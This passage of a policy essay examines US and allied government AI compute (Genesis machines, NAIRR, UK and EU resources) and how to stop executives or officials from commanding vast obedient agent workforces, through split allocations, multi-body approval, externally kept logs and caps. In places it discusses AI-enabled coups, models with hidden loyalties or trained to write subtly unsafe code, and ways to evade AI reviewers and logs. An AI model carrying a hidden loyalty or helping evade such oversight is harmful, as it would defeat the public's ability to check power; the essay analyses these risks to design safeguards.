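At the earlier rate, Solstice could run 1.25 million agents, so it would be large enough, but it is intended for different work. The American Nuclear Society's *DOE, NNSA select partners for AI supercomputers* reports that scientists will use the Argonne machines to develop and train new models, which could occupy many of the chips for weeks. The users are researchers on approved projects, which numbered 297 in the first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

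These researchers can get closed models through tools and credits donated by companies. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Shared equally, that would be about $8 million per project. But credits usually pay for time on a company's own servers, where the company can still turn the model off.

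Scientists may resist giving any of this capacity to other agencies. Lockwood wrote that Genesis began without extra funding and that the $293 million announced in March 2026 wasn't new money. By July, Burt (2026) had reported a much larger figure for the programme in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*. Zhang (2026) reported in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that the programme's leader, Darío Gil, was still denying in November that his office had diverted research funds to it, as some reports had claimed.

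The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is for academics and was started by the National Science Foundation as a pilot in January 2024, using existing machines and donations from companies. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) groups it with EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing programme, as publicly funded capacity pooled for broad access. The task force that designed NAIRR wanted $2.6 billion over six years, which is less per year than 1% of OpenAI's compute spending. The foundation has since opened a centre to give researchers more computing power, according to *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026).

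Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI. In 2025 the government promised to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030, or about 82% a year, which is fast for a government but slow by the standards of an AI laboratory. The resource's most useful feature is that the AI Security Institute has priority in using it. The EU's plans are larger. In April 2025 the European Commission set out a plan to raise €20 billion for up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. But the leading closed models are American, so European governments might need permission from the US government as well as the laboratory to run one in these facilities. June's export controls showed that the US government can refuse quickly.

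| | Size | Frontier model at scale? | Closed models on it? | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venado | 2,560 chips | For a few groups | Yes, OpenAI's o3 | Three nuclear weapons laboratories |
| Amazon's new government capacity | Up to 1.3 gigawatts | Yes, if Amazon builds it all | Yes, including Claude | Agencies that pay |
| CoreWeave and Leidos | Not announced | Unknown | None named | Intelligence agencies and the military |
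| Genesis machines at Argonne | 10,000 chips due in 2026, 100,000 later | Yes | Mostly through company credits | Scientists on approved projects |
| NAIRR | Shares of many machines | No | Mostly through company credits | Researchers and teachers |
| UK AI Research Resource | 5,448 chips at its largest site in 2025 | On a small scale | Normally no | Researchers, with priority for the AI Security Institute |
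| EU gigafactories | About 100,000 chips each, planned | Yes, once they exist | None named | Mainly companies and researchers |

### Opening research machines to agencies

A university supercomputer, even a large one, is of little use to an agency that needs a closed model. The company that owns the model won't want to put its weights, which are its most valuable file, on a machine with thousands of users. The agency can't put secret material there. Scientists often apply for time months in advance, which is too slow for a team with 30 days to test a model. The scheduling software usually expects jobs that start and finish, but AI agents need a model that is always running.

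Los Alamos overcame these obstacles by taking Venado out of open science. It moved the whole machine to a secure network and planned another one for basic research in 2026. The move is a major loss for the scientists who can no longer use Venado, and few would choose it.

Setting aside part of a new machine would burden them less. If the Energy Department put a tenth of Solstice, or 10,000 chips, on a separate secure network with cleared staff, those chips could run about 125,000 agents at the earlier rate. Weapons scientists could use the chips on ordinary days, and a rule could let CAISI or CISA interrupt that work. The department would still need a contract to get each new model onto the machine. It would also have to decide before construction, since adding separate power, cooling and security later is slow.

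In June 2026, the agency that runs the nuclear weapons laboratories announced a cloud for secret nuclear data, built with Amazon, that will host the agency's first Genesis projects.

The government could also use its control over land and permits. IFP proposed "Special Compute Zones", where the government would speed up permits and help finance power plants if companies agreed to protect their models better. IFP argues that each company underinvests in security because it fears falling behind the others. In return for the same help, the government could also ask companies to include a hall that meets the standards for classified work in each new data center. Agencies could then install chips there without waiting for a new building.

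### Open-weight models as a fallback

An agency doesn't need a laboratory's permission to run an open-weight model. It can download the parameters once, copy them to a secure network and use them indefinitely. When the government withdrew Mythos 5 in June, an agency with its own chips could have switched to an open-weight model the next day if someone had already installed and tested it.

Open-weight models aren't far behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to estimate that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

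A US spy agency would probably have to accept the longer gap. A Chinese model on an isolated network can't send secrets to Beijing, but its developers could have trained it to overlook certain things or to write subtly unsafe code, and testers might not notice. Ergo is even further behind a laboratory's own staff, by about nine months if the laboratory uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it.

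Extra compute can make up some of the difference. If the cost of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, matching today's results should cost very roughly 3.6 times as much with technology from six months ago, and 1.9 times as much with technology from three months ago. This works only for tasks the older model can do at all, and it works best where a computer can check the answers, as with the teams of small agents that Wang and colleagues tested.

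Running a model takes expertise as well as chips, as *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* notes. The companies do much of the engineering for a closed model in a classified cloud, but an agency using an open model has to do that work itself or hire a contractor. A poor setup can reduce capability more than a six-month lag behind closed models would.

The government is also starting to produce its own open models. On August 7 the Energy Department announced a programme with companies, national laboratories and universities to develop open-weight models for science, according to Sina's *美国AI4S战略进入实施阶段，能源部牵头打造“创世纪”开放科学大模型* (2026). Agencies could run these models without needing anyone's permission or having to trust a Chinese developer. But a model that specialises in chemistry or physics may not be good at finding flaws in software.

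### What control costs

Owning chips can be cheaper for an agency than renting them if it uses them enough. At IFP's figure, 50,000 chips would cost $2.25 billion to install. Spread over four years, that comes to about $590 million a year, including electricity. Renting them at the earlier hypothetical price of $3 an hour would cost $1.3 billion a year. Owning is cheaper if the agency uses the chips more than about 45% of the time, assuming it could otherwise rent only the hours it needed. The costs of staff and stricter security would raise that threshold, perhaps by a lot.

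Delay is the bigger drawback, and most of it comes from constructing the building. A secure hall with enough power and liquid cooling for 50,000 chips, about 100 megawatts, takes years to plan and build but stays useful for decades. The chips lose about a third of their value every year. A government should therefore build the halls early, as a reserve, and buy the chips late, although an empty hall is hard to defend in a budget hearing.

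Putting a model in more places gives thieves more chances to steal it. If IFP is right that companies underinvest in security, a classified site may be safer than the developer's own site, but every additional site has its own staff and suppliers. Copies at one or two well-guarded sites shared by several agencies would be easier to protect than a copy at each agency.

The laboratory can't switch off a copy of its model on an isolated network, but it can still stop sending new versions. If the copy was the best public model when the updates stopped, the best open-weight model would catch up with it in about three months at the current lag, and the best American open-weight model in about six. Owning the hardware therefore protects a government from a sudden cutoff, but within a few months its copy would be no better than what anyone can download. That could be long enough to deal with executives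 who were trying to seize power, but the government couldn't go on competing with a laboratory that had stopped cooperating.

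## Who would command the government's capacity

Most of the AI computing capacity that the US government has or plans is for the Pentagon, the spy agencies or the Energy Department, all of which answer to the president. A guarantee of computing capacity for the government is meant to stop a few executives from having a huge AI workforce to themselves, but it could give a small group of officials control of such a workforce.

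### Obedient agents in government

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson and colleagues name heads of state and military officials, alongside AI laboratory executives, as the people most likely to use AI to seize power. Even a dictator needs soldiers, clerks and tax inspectors, who can refuse an order, stall or talk to a journalist. If AI systems could do those jobs and obeyed one person, that person would no longer need anyone's cooperation. Davidson and colleagues also point out that governments have many legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. With enough agents, a president could search every opponent's records for a violation.

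*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) describes the restraints that would disappear if AI agents did officials' work. An official who refuses to break the law has some protection from dismissal, and one who obeys an illegal order may face prosecution under a later president. Neither the protection nor the threat of prosecution matters to an AI agent. Employees exposed the abuses at Abu Ghraib, but agents designed to keep government secrets won't leak them. Agents could also finish a job before a court had time to stop it.

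At the earlier hypothetical rate of eight chips per hundred agents, an office with 50,000 chips could run 625,000 agents day and night. Together they would work as many hours as 2.6 million people working 40 hours a week. The whole executive branch has nearly 3 million employees (Rozenshtein 2025, *The Unitary Artificial Executive*). An agent's hour may be worth much less than a person's, and the office might not have enough staff to check so much work. But a shortage of checkers would be less of an obstacle for a leader who wants to harass opponents, who may not care if one accusation in ten is wrong.

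The US government is still far from this. Its April 2026 inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI, about half of them deployed or in pilot, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. But Rozenshtein argued that existing tools are enough to tighten a president's control. In 2025, the administration's cost-cutting team used Meta's Llama 2 to sort federal employees' replies to an email about resigning. Meta couldn't have refused, because Llama 2 is an open-weight model.

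### The case for public control

Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off funding and courts can block an order, but none of them has as much power over a laboratory's chief executive. A government that can't run frontier models also has to take the laboratories' word for what the models do. Davidson and colleagues warned that auditors with weaker AI than the company they were checking might miss a hidden loyalty in its models.

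*The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on rebalancing power in the age of AI, argues for public AI infrastructure so that states and citizens don't depend entirely on companies. It also proposes independent oversight bodies with subpoena power. The more optimistic *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes a dossier on each government AI system for auditors to examine, and argues that AI could make government both more capable and easier to scrutinise. Agents can record every step they take, which human officials almost never do, so this is plausible if someone outside the office can read the record and act on it.

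O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that letting a president carry out the policies people voted for has real benefits. But much of a government's accountability depends on the employees whom agents would replace. Elections and lawsuits would remain, but they are slow. Unlike a laboratory's executives, a president also commands police and soldiers, so the same number of agents could do more damage under a president.

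The case for public control is strongest for testing. By the earlier estimate, about ten servers could test a new model's cyber skills in a month, although a search for hidden loyalties might need far more. A government can have that much capacity without giving one office hundreds of thousands of agents.

### Separate allocations

Davidson and colleagues recommended sharing capabilities with bodies including the legislature and outside auditors, and the government could divide its compute in the same way. Suppose it has 50,000 chips and gives 40,000 to the executive branch and 2,500 each to Congress, the courts, CAISI and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. Each of those four could run about 31,000 agents. Congress could test a model itself or examine the evidence for a claimed emergency, and judges could have experts check a technical claim without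 relying on the agency that made it.

Giving the four bodies their own chips would end the president's monopoly, but they might not use those chips against a president. O'Keefe and colleagues noted that Congress finds it harder than the president to act in a coordinated way. If the majority party controlled Congress's chips and the president belonged to that party, the chips might go unused during a scandal. Giving each party its own share would help. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so its allocation would be only nominally separate from the president's.

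The executive branch could also leave the chips running but withhold any information worth analysing. It controls most classified information, and AI agents can't audit files they don't receive. If it also runs the data center, it could cut off Congress and GAO. They would be safer with hardware at a site the executive branch doesn't operate.

Rozenshtein suggested an independent inspector general for AI, with technical staff and security clearances. He also wanted to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which once gave Congress scientific advice. He warned that inspectors can become too close to the agencies they oversee, and that Congress may understand a problem and still defer to the president.

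### Approval for large runs

*AI-Enabled Coups* suggests that orders to large groups of autonomous weapons should need approval from several people, with more approvers for bigger decisions and possibly a court veto. A similar rule could require three bodies to approve any government job that uses more than 10,000 chips, which would make it hard for one official to start a large project in secret.

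If three bodies must all approve a job, and each independently stops 70% of abusive jobs, only 2.7% of abusive jobs would get through. If the president can fire the people in charge of all three, they may all decide the same way, and 30% would get through. At least one approver should therefore be outside the executive branch. Requiring three approvals would also block more legitimate requests than requiring one. If each body independently refuses 10% of them, 27% would fail to get all three approvals.

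The rule would need an exception for urgent jobs, because defenders can't wait for three committees during a cyberattack. But a president could routinely use the exception to get around the rule. Rozenshtein counted more than 40 national emergencies in force at once. It would be safer to let an emergency job start immediately but stop it after, say, 48 hours unless the other bodies approve it.

A threshold based on size would also miss some of the worst abuses. If an agency used AI agents to profile a million people, processing 100,000 tokens about each, the job would take 100 billion tokens. Ten of the earlier hypothetical servers, containing 80 chips in total, could handle that in a month. The rule would have to cover certain purposes, such as searching Americans' records, regardless of the job's size.

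Officials can also learn what gets approved. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, modelled what happens when one government builds a predictable review process and a later one inherits it. Stable rules and good records make blatant violations easier to catch, but a bad-faith successor can also use them to learn which requests pass. If an AI reviewer catches 95% of abusive requests, an official who submits 20 versions of the same request has a 64% chance of getting at least one through, assuming each has an independent 5% chance of passing. Counting and limiting resubmissions would help, as would sending repeated requests to a person. Peterson argued that designers should consider how a later government might exploit rules and audits, not that they should avoid using them.

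### Logs that someone else keeps

An agency that keeps its own logs can delete them. If GAO or a court-appointed auditor kept them, an official planning something illegal would have to expect that a later Congress or prosecutor would read them. Logs could partly replace leaks, which AI agents would never make. They also help detect misuse that no single request reveals. Davidson and colleagues noted that finding a software flaw looks much the same whether the user means to fix it or exploit it, and that some patterns become visible only over many sessions.

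The auditor would need its own compute. In the example, the executive's 40,000 chips can write about 1.7 trillion tokens a day. Models need less compute to read text than to write it. If reading takes a fifth as much (an invented figure), the auditor would need 8,000 chips to read everything. GAO's 2,500 chips could read about 31%. That is a large sample, provided GAO chooses what to read and the agency can't predict the choice.

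The easiest way for an office to avoid the logs is to use AI outside the logged systems, such as by running an open-weight model on rented chips that the auditor doesn't know about. The auditor would therefore also need to see what agencies spend on computing. An agency could also classify its logs so highly that nobody at GAO is allowed to open them, so a law creating the system would have to give named auditors clearance in advance.

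O'Keefe and colleagues asked whether government AI could send reports to congressional committees automatically, or alert Congress to apparent abuse. Auditors would then not have to search for abuse themselves, but an administration that controls the model could turn the alerts off. A scheduled daily message would at least make an interruption obvious.

A bipartisan Senate bill would require large AI contractors to tell the Pentagon who has access to their models' parameters and to report thefts within 72 hours (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). These reports could help catch insiders at a laboratory, but they would go to the executive branch. Auditors who meter laboratories' internal use would collect similarly sensitive records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to control AI chips, repeats a warning that oppressive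 policymakers could misuse chip registries. It would be safer if no single branch held all the records.

### Limits on one office

A cap is simpler than approval or logs because nobody has to judge what a job is for. If each office is limited to 5,000 chips at once, an official who runs a single office can command at most about 62,500 agents. The data center's operator can enforce the cap with the software that assigns chips to jobs.

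Under a cap of 5,000 chips per office, a president could still get 40,000 chips by giving the same order to eight offices. One office could also run 5,000 chips for eight weeks and do as much work as 40,000 chips could in one week. The cap should count the chips of everyone acting on the same instructions together, and limit total use over a month as well as use at any one time. Even then, it would restrain a rogue agency head much better than a president. Only a cap on the whole executive branch would limit a president, and it would also limit legitimate work such as defending federal networks.

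### "Any lawful use" as a test of contracts

A government could also accept limits in its contracts with laboratories. Davidson and colleagues thought this was especially promising, partly because a government can't change a supplier's terms on its own. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested this claim.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that within 180 days the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", according to *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026). He also told the department to use models free of company policies that might limit lawful military work. Anthropic kept its terms but lost much of the Pentagon's business. By September, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

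OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and listed limits based largely on existing law and Pentagon policy. After a public backlash, it added a ban on "intentionally" using its system for domestic surveillance of Americans, according to its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Tillipman argued that such limits let the government decide first what the law means, while a company's objection may take months or years to resolve. She also thought the word "intentionally" could leave a large gap. If agents searched location data for a foreign spy's contacts and produced profiles of thousands of Americans who happened to be nearby, the Pentagon could say it never meant to monitor them. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* raised the same problem of incidental collection.

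OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government breaks the terms, but by then the misuse would already have happened. Tillipman noted that the company might not be able to leave, because the administration was reportedly ready to use government powers to keep Anthropic's model until it had a replacement.

OpenAI's better protection is technical, because the company runs filters that can block a request immediately and its cleared staff take part in the work. But this protection depends on OpenAI controlling how the model runs. If the government had its own copy on hardware the company couldn't reach, government staff could remove the filters and retrain the model to refuse less. Such an arrangement would prevent a laboratory from cutting off the government's access, but it would also remove the laboratory's power to stop abuse by the government.

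The Pentagon has shown interest in a model that refuses less. A contract document released through a lawsuit included a request that OpenAI provide "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). OpenAI said this was a draft clause that it had rejected. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The lawsuit produced more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted (Biddle, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026). Outsiders can't enforce the terms or complain about a breach if they can't find out which terms are in force.

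The NSA's planned contract with Anthropic is a partial counterexample. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, it kept a limit on surveillance, and the White House wanted it to be a template for other companies. But the NSA needed Anthropic's model and gave up little to get it, whereas the Pentagon had other suppliers. Dividing a government's reserve among several laboratories protects the government from a shutdown, but it also makes it easier to drop any laboratory that objects.

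Some critics don't want companies setting these limits. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* calls the practice "reverse regulation" and warns against letting private firms decide fundamental questions of privacy and national security. Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does "all lawful use" of AI mean?* (2026) describes legality as only a minimum, and one that will seem less reliable as AI improves. Both criticisms support setting the limits by statute, which could cover every supplier as well as open-weight models on the government's own machines.

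Rozenshtein warned that a president can veto limits on presidential power. Congress could attach the limits to the funding for chips, so that a president who vetoed the limits would also lose the funding. Because chips become outdated quickly, the executive would have to keep asking for more, and Congress could check each time whether agencies had followed the rules.
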